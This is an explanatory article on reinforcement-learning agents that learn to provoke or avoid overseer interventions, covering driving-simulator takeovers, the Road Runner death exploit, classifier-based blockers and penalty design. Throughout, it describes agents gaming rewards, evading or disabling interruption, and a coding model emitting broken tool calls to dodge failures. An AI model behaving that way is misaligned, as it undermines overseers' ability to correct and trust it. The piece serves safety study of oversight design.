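# Agents that learn to provoke oversight interventions because intervention pays off

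## What it means for an intervention to pay

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Trial and error can wreck a robot or crash a car, so an overseer, either a person or a second program, often watches the training and steps in when something goes wrong. An intervention is any act of the overseer that changes what happens next. Many interventions leave the agent better off than it was just before, so the agent can learn to provoke them. For example, an agent driving a simulated car may learn to steer off the road because a human then takes the wheel. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) aimed to prevent this in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*.

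The opposite worry is an agent that loses reward whenever someone interrupts it and so learns to disable the interruption button. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for agents that would learn neither to prevent interruption nor to seek it. Both problems can arise when interruption changes how much reward an agent expects.

### Reward, value and the critic

At each step the agent observes a state (for a car, its position, speed and surroundings), takes an action, receives a number, the reward, and arrives in a new state. A rule for choosing actions is a policy. Training tries to raise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes it as

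G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10, and half a point at every step adds up to 5.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there, and the value of an action is the return it can expect after taking that action. The Bellman equation expresses value recursively, as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

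Many systems learn with two components, an actor and a critic. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the actor as choosing actions and the critic as estimating their value. Training moves the actor toward actions the critic rates highly. The critic can update its estimate for one step before the episode ends by using its own estimate for the next step, a procedure known as bootstrapping. For example, if the critic rates a state at 5, the next reward is 0, and the following state is rated at 10, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way to that target, from 5 to 5.4. Over repeated updates, a good outcome raises the rating of whatever came before it, including mistakes that someone else corrected.

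It also matters whose behaviour the critic values. On-policy learning estimates the value of the behaviour carried out, while off-policy learning uses the same data to estimate the value of a different policy. Bista's examples are Sarsa, which bootstraps from the next action actually taken, and Q-learning, which bootstraps from the highest-rated action regardless of which one was taken. When an overseer can intervene, the next action may be the overseer's, so an on-policy critic can include the overseer's skill in its estimate of the agent's future reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that Q-learning ignores such replacements of its actions once it has converged.

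That immunity covers only replaced actions. A reset changes the state itself, and Q-learning values the new state like any other. The immunity also depends on the training data recording the executed action. If the data instead pair the agent's rejected proposal with the good result of the overseer's correction, Q-learning credits the proposal, which is why Bista insists on logging the executed action.

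### What an intervention gives the agent

Interventions come in five main kinds, and each can be worth something different.

- A reset returns the agent or its surroundings to an earlier or starting state. The agent escapes a bad position, and may get a second chance at rewards it has already collected.
- In a takeover the overseer controls the system for one or more steps. The agent collects the rewards of a better controller and often gets the controls back in a better place.
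- An override replaces a single action before it takes effect. The agent is spared the consequences of its own choice, so a dangerous proposal may cost it nothing.
- An answer to a help request supplies information, typically the right action, which the agent would otherwise have to discover at its own expense.
- Shutdown ends the episode. Ordinarily nothing follows it, so it is worth zero. That still beats carrying on if carrying on means steady losses, and a designer who attaches a reward to shutdown raises its worth further.

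### The condition, with numbers

To provoke an intervention is to act so as to make it more likely because such actions earned more reward. Provoking pays when

r − p + γV(after) > V(ordinary).

Here r is the immediate reward of the provoking action, and p is any intervention penalty the designer imposes when the agent triggers the overseer. V(after) is the value of the situation that follows, taking into account whatever the overseer then does, and V(ordinary) is the value of the best action that does not trigger the overseer.

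Suppose a car drives passably and its discount factor is 0.9. Ordinary driving is worth 5. A reckless swerve earns no immediate reward, but it brings in an expert whose driving is worth 10 from the next step on. The swerve is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than ordinary driving. A penalty of 3 reduces this to 6, so swerving is still better. At a penalty of 4 the two are equal, and a penalty of 5 reduces the swerve's value to 4, which makes ordinary driving better.

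The result depends on how long the expert stays and how reliably the expert responds. If the expert earns 1 per step and hands back control after one step, the swerve is worth 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.95, slightly less than ordinary driving. If the expert stays for two steps, the swerve is worth about 5.36 and is again the better choice. If an unanswered swerve ends in a crash worth nothing, provoking the expert is better than ordinary driving only when the expert responds more than five times in nine.

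The agent can learn this without wanting anything or having any concept of an expert. Suppose its critic has already learned the values of 5 and 10, initially rates the swerve at 0, and has a learning rate of 0.1. Each time the car swerves by accident and the expert steps in, the rating moves a tenth of the way toward 9. After the eighth such swerve, the rating is about 5.1, which is higher than the rating of ordinary driving, so from then on the agent chooses to swerve. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) similarly argues that an agent unaware of its stop button can still stumble on actions that block its operator, and learn that they lead to longer trials and more reward.

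The literature often uses stronger language. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that "deliberately behaves dangerously to deceive the expert into taking over". This describes the behaviour vividly, but the mechanism the paper analyses is reward maximisation, and "provoking" refers only to behaviour that training reinforced. A more capable system might also represent its overseer and plan around them, but that claim would need separate evidence.

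### The trouble with penalties

Raising the penalty to discourage provoked takeovers can give the agent a reason to resist justified ones. Suppose the same car reaches an icy bend where it will probably crash without a takeover, so driving on is worth only 2. A takeover here is justified. With a penalty of 5, it is worth 9 − 5 = 4 to the agent, which has no reason to resist. With a penalty of 8, it is worth only 1, so the agent does better by keeping the expert out, perhaps by masking the skid until it is too late or, if it can, by disabling the expert's controls.

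Any penalty between 4 and 7 works in both of these places. The range narrows as the danger gets milder. At a bend where driving on is worth 4.8, any penalty above 4.2 makes the agent prefer to avoid the takeover, and designers rarely know values that precisely. The penalty that leaves the agent indifferent is r + γV(after) − V(ordinary), which changes from state to state. A fixed penalty cannot match it everywhere, so some proposals for shutdown compute an exact compensation instead.

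An intervention that only deprives the agent of reward has the same effect as an excessive penalty. In one small test environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent must cross a cell to reach its goal, and half the time the cell holds it until the episode ends. The agent gets the most reward by taking a longer route and pressing a button that disables the interruption. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two forms of evasion. An agent can steer toward states where the overseer has less reach, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch in advance. It can also choose actions that don't trigger the overseer at that moment, or develop a policy that looks acceptable on inspection but isn't.

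Rewarding the agent during an interruption has the reverse problem. *Enter the Matrix* mentions adding enough reward that the agent loses nothing by being interrupted, but by the condition above, too large a reward gives the agent a reason to provoke the interruption. Designers want the agent to be indifferent, meaning that it gains nothing by making an intervention more or less likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained in *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) that such an agent will not try to stop its programmers from intervening or try to force them to intervene.

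Penalizing interventions is also difficult because people react late. Li and colleagues note that by the time a human grabs the wheel, the agent may already be steering out of danger. A constant penalty then punishes the right action. They scale the penalty by how much the agent's action differs from the human's, which worked better in their comparison, and apply it only to the first step of a takeover. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also penalizes only the first step, on the grounds that the human causes the states that follow.

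### Provocation, dependence and overvaluation

An agent that crashes as soon as its overseer leaves may have been provoking interventions, but it may instead depend on the overseer, or its critic may have overvalued the actions that preceded each rescue. Papers on overseen training report all three findings, sometimes in the same paragraph, and each requires different evidence.

To say that an agent provokes interventions is to make a claim about what causes its behavior. A high intervention rate does not establish that cause, since an unskilled agent also needs frequent intervention. A rise in triggering actions over the course of training is stronger evidence, if it occurs in situations where the agent has a workable alternative. The best evidence comes from changing the payoff. If the agent is provoking interventions, the triggering actions should fade when the benefit is removed or interventions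 are penalized, and return when the benefit is restored. Li and colleagues made a comparison of this sort when they trained a simulated driver without the intervention cost.

Dependence shows up in an unaided test, an evaluation with the overseer removed. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) study teams of robots that must reach their goals without colliding. During training, a safety filter changes each unsafe action just enough to prevent a collision. A policy trained this way with a standard actor-critic method collided in 98% of episodes when the filter was removed. Their explanation is that the filter turns many different proposed actions into the same safe action, so the data don't show that some of them were dangerous, and that it keeps the robots out of near-collisions they could have learned from. This explanation does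 not involve the robots provoking the filter.

To detect a policy's dependence on its safety layer before the layer is removed, Bista suggests measuring how far the layer shifts each proposed action relative to the size of that action. If this ratio is still high at deployment, the policy has not learned the constraints. Whether that is a fault depends on the design. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) keeps the filter in place after training, so the policy can rely on it. Even so, the paper cites earlier findings that a policy unaware of its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions.

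The critic overvalues an action when its estimate is higher than the return the action brings without human help. In the worked example, the swerve's value of 9 is accurate while the expert is on duty, but without the expert the swerve ends in a crash and a return of 0. Bootstrapping spreads the error to the estimates for earlier steps. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a paper on training robots with human corrections, notes that when a later human recovery leads to success, this can raise the estimated value of the robot's own earlier mistakes. *Q-OIL* (2026) deliberately adds a bonus to the steps in which a human intervenes, and uses separate critics to stop that bonus from spreading to the states before the intervention.

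An inflated estimate from the critic can lead the actor to provoke interventions, because the actor follows the critic. It may not do so if the actor is also learning to imitate the human's corrections, or if a penalty outweighs the error. Gadipudi and colleagues trace part of their 98% to overvalued unsafe proposals, but this doesn't show that triggering the filter brought their robots extra reward.

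The unaided test cannot establish on its own whether an agent provokes interventions. An agent that provokes them will often fail the test, but so will one that merely depends on them. An agent can also pass the test and still provoke interventions. If the car in the example can observe whether an expert is aboard, it may drive tolerably by itself and still swerve whenever an expert is there to intervene, since 9 is more than 5. To detect this, an experimenter has to compare the agent's behaviour in the same situations with and without the overseer present.

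## Dying on purpose in Road Runner, and other endings that pay

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that a coyote chases along a desert road. The Farama Foundation's documentation for AI researchers, *RoadRunner*, lists 100 points for a pile of birdseed and 1,000 for getting a truck to hit the coyote. The player starts with three lives and loses one each time the coyote catches the bird. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to get the bird killed because doing so raises their score.

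Earlier researchers had already noticed the exploit. If the bird dies at the right moment, the game makes the agent repeat part of Level 1. The agent plays Level 1 well, but Level 2 takes a long time to master, so it scores more by repeating that part than by moving on. The game's designers presumably meant the replay as a setback, but dying is the better choice for this agent whenever the discounted value of the replay is greater than the value of Level 2.

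Each death also uses up a life, which should discourage dying. But the Road Runner agents had a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a point 500 steps away is worth less than a hundredth of a point now, and the end of the game hardly affects their choices until it is close. A human player would accept a few bad rounds on Level 2 to learn it, but an agent that keeps dying on Level 1 gets no practice on Level 2, so its estimate of Level 2's value stays low.

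Later agents score far more. *Agent57* (2020) reports scores of about 243,000 for the Agent57 system and 613,000 for MuZero, compared with a human average of 7,845. We can't tell from these totals whether either system replays Level 1, because the exploit also earns points.

Video Pinball also rewards an ending. The agent in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) first sends the ball through one pipe four times, which earns an extra ball. It then switches to a pipe on the other side, which builds up a bonus that the game awards when the ball is lost. It keeps the ball fairly safe while doing this, so it seems to have made losing the ball hurt its score less without trying to lose it.

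### Blocking the deaths

Saunders and colleagues wanted agents to learn without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they chose stand-ins: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on Level 1 in Road Runner. An overseer could prevent each of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

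Their scheme had three steps:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a human watched a new agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the human sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. The system stored each game state and proposed action, along with whether the human had blocked it.
2. The researchers paused the game and trained an image classifier, which they called the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions. They set its threshold so that it would block some safe actions rather than let a catastrophic one through.
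3. The Blocker, now acting as a shield, took over from the human for 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed. It stayed on for good.

In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with oversight learned to play well with zero catastrophes, while agents without it had more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker even worked on an agent that the researchers had previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

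Road Runner was harder, because there are more ways to die and because some of them pay.

| Road Runner agent | Deaths per frame | Frames per death |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 | 200 |
| First classifier, average | 0.002 | 500 |
| Classifier retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

With the first classifier, deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames they climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The average does not show this rise. The researchers saw in videos that the Blocker was still preventing the usual version of the exploit, but the agent had found another version, in which the bird died in circumstances that the classifier did not recognize as dangerous.

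The agent was penalized for attempts to die that the Blocker caught, but when the Blocker missed one, the agent got to replay Level 1 without a penalty. Ordinary trial and error will eventually find that difference. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as performing a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

To repair the Blocker, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in its 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained it. This cut the death rate by a factor of 20, so part of the weakness came from careless labeling. But the agent still died once every 10,000 frames, and in preliminary experiments it had found different gaps in an even earlier Blocker.

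The late deaths are good evidence of provocation, because the agent was well trained by then and the bird can easily outrun the coyote on Level 1. This assumes that "provocation" can include triggering a reset that the game performs by itself. The death rate had also spiked a few times earlier in the run, but reward fell during those spikes, so the researchers attributed them to ordinary failures of the Blocker. A more direct test would be to send the bird to Level 2 after each death and see whether the deaths stop.

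More labels would presumably help, but collecting enough of them takes longer as the agent improves. The Pong Blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophes. At first, one frame in 166 contained a catastrophe, so a human labeling a frame every 0.8 seconds had enough examples after about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one frame in 100,000 contained one. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days.

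### Why a huge penalty wasn't enough

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. After the human phase, agents in this comparison were free to cause catastrophes but lost a large amount of reward each time. In Pong the penalty exceeded the best return the agents achieved by 46, and in Road Runner by 15,000. No catastrophe could earn that back. Nor did the size of the penalty risk teaching the agent to resist a justified intervention, since no death on Level 1 was ever justified. (In Space Invaders the software clipped every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out a penalty of this size.)

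Catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped. In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from old data as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no penalties. Further updates gradually overwrite what it learned about the zone, until it goes back in and has to relearn to avoid it.

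They tested this by counting how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe. It made 0.012 attempts per episode with learning switched on and 0.003 with learning switched off. An agent that always took its top-rated action made 0.079 attempts per episode while learning and none when learning stopped, so random exploration can't be the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

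The agent was not causing these catastrophes to provoke intervention, because it lost far more reward from them than it could gain. The Blocker protects against them because its training has finished, so it does not forget what it learned.

### When the end counts as zero

In Road Runner, play continues after a death. In many other tasks the episode ends, and the learning algorithm counts all later reward as zero. The agent then has an incentive to end the episode if it expects to lose reward by continuing, and to avoid ending it if it expects to gain reward.

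Suppose a robot needs three steps to cross a room, each step earns −1, and there is no discounting. Crossing gives a return of −3. If the robot falls over on the first step, the episode ends with a return of −1, so training favors falling over. If 2 is added to every reward, crossing gives +3 and falling gives +1, so training favors crossing, even though the room and the robot are the same.

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c × n to the return of an episode that lasts n steps. If all episodes have the same length, the best behavior stays the same. If the agent can affect the length, a positive constant favors long episodes and a negative one favors short episodes. With the original rewards, crossing is worthwhile only if the prize for reaching the far side is greater than 2. With the raised rewards, if arriving ends the episode, the robot does better to wander about and never arrive.

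One remedy is to keep counting rewards after the episode ends. If the robot still receives −1 for each of the two steps it misses by falling, falling and crossing both total −3. Adding 2 to every reward, including those two, brings both totals to +3. The constant no longer affects which outcome scores higher, and a prize of any size for crossing is enough to make it the better choice.

Assigning zero future value after a death is sometimes useful. In their settings for Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues treat each lost life as the end of an episode for learning purposes, even though the game continues, so points scored after a death never raise the value of the action that caused it. They list no such setting for Road Runner, where it would have removed the incentive for the exploit.

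Researchers who train simulated walking robots usually end the trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results, explains that this saves computing time and keeps the penalties for thrashing on the ground from lowering the value of the good steps before the fall. The cutoff also prevents the robot from discovering other ways to move. When one team removed it and rewarded new behaviors, the robot dropped at once and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

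In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved the general point for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer could run, and for related agents. The probabilities that such an agent's model assigns to the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. If there are only two, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, they treat the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They show that, for an agent that maximizes value, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero.

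An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if rewards are never negative, and seek it if they are always negative. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a tripwire, so that an agent shuts itself down once it becomes capable enough to do so. They add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk.

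The result is less clear-cut for an agent that has to learn about its environment. AIXI observes only histories in which it has survived, and it becomes more confident that its course of action is safe as it survives more risks. The Road Runner agent, by contrast, can die thousands of times and learn what comes next.

### Imitators that dawdle or give up

The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where nobody writes the reward by hand. In the adversarial version, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's behavior from an expert's, and the agent earns reward for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that the usual formulas for turning the discriminator's output D into a reward favor long or short episodes before any learning takes place.

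The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going, while log D is never positive, so the agent gains by ending it. A third formula combines the two and can have either sign. But early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy behavior from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

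Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 earns about 0.3 each time, and the move to the goal earns about 0.477. The backward move earns roughly zero because the expert never makes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the agent gets more reward for taking the detour than for copying the expert.

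They also found the bias in practice. On Hopper, a simulated robot task that rewards staying in play, they replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5. The agent had no expert data and got the same positive reward for every action, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score. On tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations.

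They learned a reward for the state after an episode ends. They added a marker for "episode over" to both the expert's data and the agent's, so the discriminator could estimate whether being finished was typical of the expert. The agent's final return then included the learned reward for staying in that state. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

### Language models and discarded attempts

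Developers of language models can create a zero of this kind by throwing away failed attempts. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case involving Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor that trains on its interactions with real users. Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

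The arithmetic is the same as for the robot. If success earns +1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success is worth −0.6, so an attempt that doesn't count, worth 0, is better. A task with a 70% chance is worth +0.4, so trying is better. The developers fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. Their brief account gives no figures for how often this happened, but the behavior appeared where failure was likely, as expected from the incentive.

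When developers train a language model, they usually set a maximum answer length, and an answer that hits it is cut off before it reaches a conclusion. *DAPO* (2025) warns that punishing these answers can confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid, and tries leaving them out of the update. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports trying this too. Accuracy among the finished answers rose, but the share of answers cut off also rose steadily, and overall accuracy fell. Skywork's developers called this apparent reward hacking and went back to counting cut-off answers as failures.

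This is weaker evidence than the Composer case, because leaving an unfinished answer out of training does not reward it. But wrong answers are still penalized and unfinished ones are not, so on hard questions a model can drift toward not finishing. Other results depend on the length limit. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, found that leaving out cut-off answers made responses longer under a limit of 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but shorter under a limit of 8,000. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the practice helped stabilize training at shorter limits, but at 32,000 tokens the model did better and wrote more concisely when cut-off answers were penalized.

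## Driving off the road so that the expert takes over

In Road Runner, the agent gained another try at an easy level. An agent learning to drive can gain more directly from a takeover, because its overseer drives better than it does. Peng and colleagues built a training method called Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO) around such an overseer. When they tested it without the part that discourages takeovers, the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road.

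### The expert and the switch

The expert in EGPO is a driving program that the researchers had already trained at length, with extra penalties for dangerous actions. On its own, it reaches the destination in 86% of test episodes.

At every step the agent proposes some steering and acceleration, and a switch looks up how probable that action is under the expert's policy. If the probability is at least a threshold η, the car carries out the agent's proposal. If it is lower, the expert chooses the action instead, and the switch records an intervention. The car therefore follows a mixture of two policies:

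π̂(a|s) = π(a|s) × [1 if E(a|s) ≥ η, otherwise 0] + E(a|s) × F(s)

Here π̂(a|s) is the probability that the car carries out action a in state s, π is the agent's policy, E is the expert's policy, and F(s) is the probability that the agent proposes an action the switch rejects.

Suppose the agent keeps to its lane on 70% of steps and tries to swerve on the other 30%, while the expert always keeps to the lane. The switch rejects every swerve, so the expert drives for 30% of the steps and the car stays in its lane. The reward is the same as if the agent had never tried to swerve.

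The switch evaluates each step separately, so the expert stays in control for as long as the agent's proposals remain unacceptable. If the agent always proposes to leave the road, the expert drives for the whole episode.

Peng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the risk during training. The bound falls as the expert makes fewer errors and as η rises. But a strict switch leaves the agent little room to explore, and performance dropped as they raised η above 0.05.

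### What happened without a charge for takeovers

The experiments used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and other obstacles. The agent earned reward for progress toward its destination and a bonus of 20 for arriving. It trained on 100 scenes for about 200,000 steps, equivalent to 11 hours of driving. The researchers tested it without the expert on 50 other scenes and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

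| Version of EGPO | Return | Collisions and similar costs per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 388.37 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| No charge for takeovers | 38.31 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| No feedback controller for the charge | 338.80 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| No environmental reward | 379.91 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Fixed distance rules instead of the switch | 339.10 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

Without a penalty for takeovers, the expert took over extremely often during training. When tested without the expert, the agent drove off the road and never reached its destination. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, leaving the road ends the episode, so the return of 38 is roughly the reward the agent collected before it drove off.

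The same kind of agent learned to drive almost as reliably as the expert when it was penalized for takeovers, so the failure does not come from a lack of ability. Without the penalty, the success rate was zero for every seed, which rules out a single unlucky run.

### Did the agent learn to summon the expert?

Peng and colleagues explain the result as provocation. This is plausible, but the details of the method make it less straightforward than it sounds.

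When the expert takes over, EGPO records the expert's action as the one that led to the next state. Its critic is off-policy and bootstraps from an action the agent itself would choose next. Langlois and Everitt's result for Q-learning implies that a learner of roughly this type should not end up crediting the expert's rescue to the swerve that the expert rejected.

The critic may still overrate the swerve for another reason. The car never carries out a rejected proposal, so the critic has no data on where it leads and, as a neural network, generalizes from similar actions. Near the boundary, most actions in its data come from an expert steering back and earning reward. EGPO includes a correction that lowers the critic's rating of the agent's own actions in takeover states and raises its rating of the expert's, but this evidently wasn't enough without the penalty for takeovers. Peng and colleagues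 did not report the critic's estimates for rejected actions, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

Removing the penalty for takeovers also removes the main way the agent learns which proposals the expert rejects. Without it, the agent might drift toward the boundary because it has never experienced the consequences of crossing it, much as Gadipudi and colleagues' robots failed to learn about collisions. A cleaner experiment would leave the penalty out and change only how much the agent gains from a takeover, for example by having the expert stop the car and wait. If the agent then kept away from the boundary, the expert's driving must have been what attracted it.

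The ablation also can't show that the agent represented the expert. The agent observes its own speed, heading and steering, directions to its destination, and 240 distance measurements to nearby objects. None of these indicates whether an expert is on duty. The agent therefore also drives toward the boundary in the tests, where no expert will take over.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) report more direct evidence about the payoff in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. They tried giving the agent a reward of +1 for every step on which a human was in control. With a discount factor of 0.99, permanent human control would then be worth 100. The agent misbehaved constantly so that the human always had to drive, and it learned nothing useful however much help it got. They had also wanted to give each rejected proposal −1, but the car never carried out those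 proposals, so there was no next state to bootstrap from and the critic could not learn from the penalty in the usual way. This agent, too, therefore lacked a direct training signal about its mistakes, and the brief account gives no figures. But here the designers had created the reward for takeovers themselves, and the agent behaved as one would expect under that reward.

### A price that adjusts itself

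EGPO discourages takeovers by setting a cap on them. The agent should earn as much as it can while satisfying

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ C

where E here means the expected value, cₜ is 1 if the expert controls step t and 0 otherwise, and C is the cap. Peng and colleagues set C to 20, in episodes of up to 1,500 steps.

A standard way to enforce a limit of this kind is to turn it into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The agent tries to maximize

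expected return − λ × (expected interventions − C)

while the training procedure chooses the λ, zero or higher, that makes this quantity smallest. When interventions exceed the cap, the bracket is positive, so λ goes up. When they are below the cap, λ goes down.

For example, suppose the cap is 20 interventions, and one way of driving earns a reward of 100 with 60 interventions while another earns 70 with 10. If the penalty per intervention, λ, is zero, the first is better. At λ = 0.5, the first scores 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 80 and the second 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 75. At λ = 0.6 both score 76, and at any higher λ the agent does better by driving more independently. The cap doesn't affect this comparison, because it adds the same λC to both scores. It only determines whether λ rises or falls.

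An agent may cause a takeover several steps before it happens, for instance by entering a bend too fast. EGPO therefore trains a second critic, which estimates future interventions in the same way that the first estimates future reward. The actor learns to favor actions with a high value of

Q(reward) − λ × Q(interventions).

The second critic can deter a reckless proposal only if it associates the intervention with the proposal rather than with the expert's correction. The published equations do not state this explicitly.

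The remaining problem is how fast to change the price. The simplest method raises λ a little after each round of training in which interventions exceed the cap and lowers it a little after each round in which they don't. The price is then a running total of past errors. It stays high for a while after the agent has improved, and by the time it has come down, takeovers may be climbing again. Peng and colleagues found this highly unstable, so they used a PID controller, a common device in engineering for keeping a quantity near a target:

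λ = 5δ + 0.01 × (sum of δ so far) + 0.1 × (latest change in δ)

δ is the average number of interventions per episode minus the cap. If the average is 60, δ is 40 and the first term is 200. If the average then falls to 20, that term immediately drops to zero, while the sum still reflects the earlier excess. Without the controller, success fell from 0.85 to 0.67.

This penalty rule doesn't eliminate takeovers. The penalty falls while the agent is below the cap, so the agent can still use some help and does best to use it where the expert adds the most. The penalty is also the same in every state, whether a rescue was necessary or provoked. And it can rise when the agent has no way to reduce interventions. When Peng and colleagues set η to 1, so that the expert made every decision, the penalty became very large and damaged the training.

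When they set all environmental rewards to zero, the agent still succeeded in 79% of tests, compared with 57% to 66% for the imitation-learning methods they tried. The agent could evidently learn most of what it needed to know about driving from the expert's interventions. It could not have avoided the penalty by standing still, presumably because an expert rarely stands still on a clear road, so the switch would have rejected that too.

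### Charging more for bigger mistakes

Li and colleagues dropped the environmental reward in their next method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO). They replaced the expert program with a person at a steering wheel, who could take over at any time by pressing a paddle.

HACO trains its critic without rewards. At each takeover, it raises the critic's rating of the human's action and lowers the rating of the action the agent proposed. Bootstrapping, with every reward counted as zero, then spreads these ratings to earlier steps. After 30,000 training steps, about 50 minutes of driving, the agent succeeded in 83% of tests without human help. The human had driven for 27% of the training steps, and takeovers became less frequent as training went on.

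Even without the reward, the agent still had an incentive to provoke takeovers, because the human's actions now have a high value and the steps leading up to a takeover can inherit part of it. When Li and colleagues also removed the cost of interventions, the agent again drove directly toward the boundary and never succeeded in tests. This was a single run with one human supervisor, so it is weaker evidence than EGPO's results from five seeds.

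HACO's intervention cost depends on how far the agent's action differs from the human's:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the two actions)

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking, which the formula treats as an arrow. The cost is 0 if the agent's and the human's arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. For example, the cost is 2 if the agent accelerates without steering while the human brakes without steering.

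Li and colleagues compared this with a flat cost of 1 per takeover, under which the car stayed at its starting point throughout the tests. They attribute its failure to move to the delay in human reactions. As in EGPO's ablation, the return was very low and success was zero, but the two failures need opposite fixes. The agent in EGPO's ablation needed a stronger reason to avoid takeovers, while this one had apparently learned to avoid doing anything that might cause one.

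The cosine cost also has a loophole, because it ignores the size of an action. Full throttle and light acceleration point in the same direction, so an agent that speeds until the human takes over and accelerates gently incurs no cosine cost. The agent does incur one if the human brakes, and Li and colleagues don't report that it exploited the loophole. They report that their agents drove cautiously and often gave way at intersections, because the human supervisors usually rescued the car by slowing it down.

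### One long takeover or several short ones

HACO charges for only the first step of a takeover. Huang and colleagues kept this rule and the cosine cost in HAIM-DRL, and added a second cost for accelerating in ways that disturb the traffic behind. EGPO charges for every step that the expert controls. Leaving discounting aside, the difference is large:

| Pricing rule | One takeover of 50 steps | Ten takeovers of 5 steps |
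|---|---|---|
| EGPO: price λ for each step | 50λ | 50λ |
| Flat charge of 1 for the first step | 1 | 10 |
| HACO and HAIM-DRL: cosine cost for the first step | 0 to 2 | 0 to 20 |

If the agent is penalized only on the first step of each takeover, it does better to cause one serious emergency than several minor ones. Suppose the expert earns a reward of 1 per step and the agent earns 0.5 by itself, so each step of a takeover gains the agent 0.5. A first-step penalty of 5 makes takeovers of fewer than 10 steps a net loss, but takeovers of more than 10 steps still increase the agent's total reward. A penalty of more than 0.5 on every step makes takeovers of any length a net loss.

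How far an agent can exploit this depends on what ends the takeover. In HACO, the human decides when to return control, so the agent can prolong a takeover only by getting the car into more trouble beforehand. In EGPO, the switch is automatic and the agent could keep the expert driving by continuing to propose unacceptable actions, so penalizing only the first step of a takeover would be much riskier.

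Penalizing the agent for every step of human control has a different drawback. The penalty then depends on the human's choices as well as the agent's, so a cautious supervisor who keeps control for an extra 20 steps makes the original mistake look 20 steps worse.

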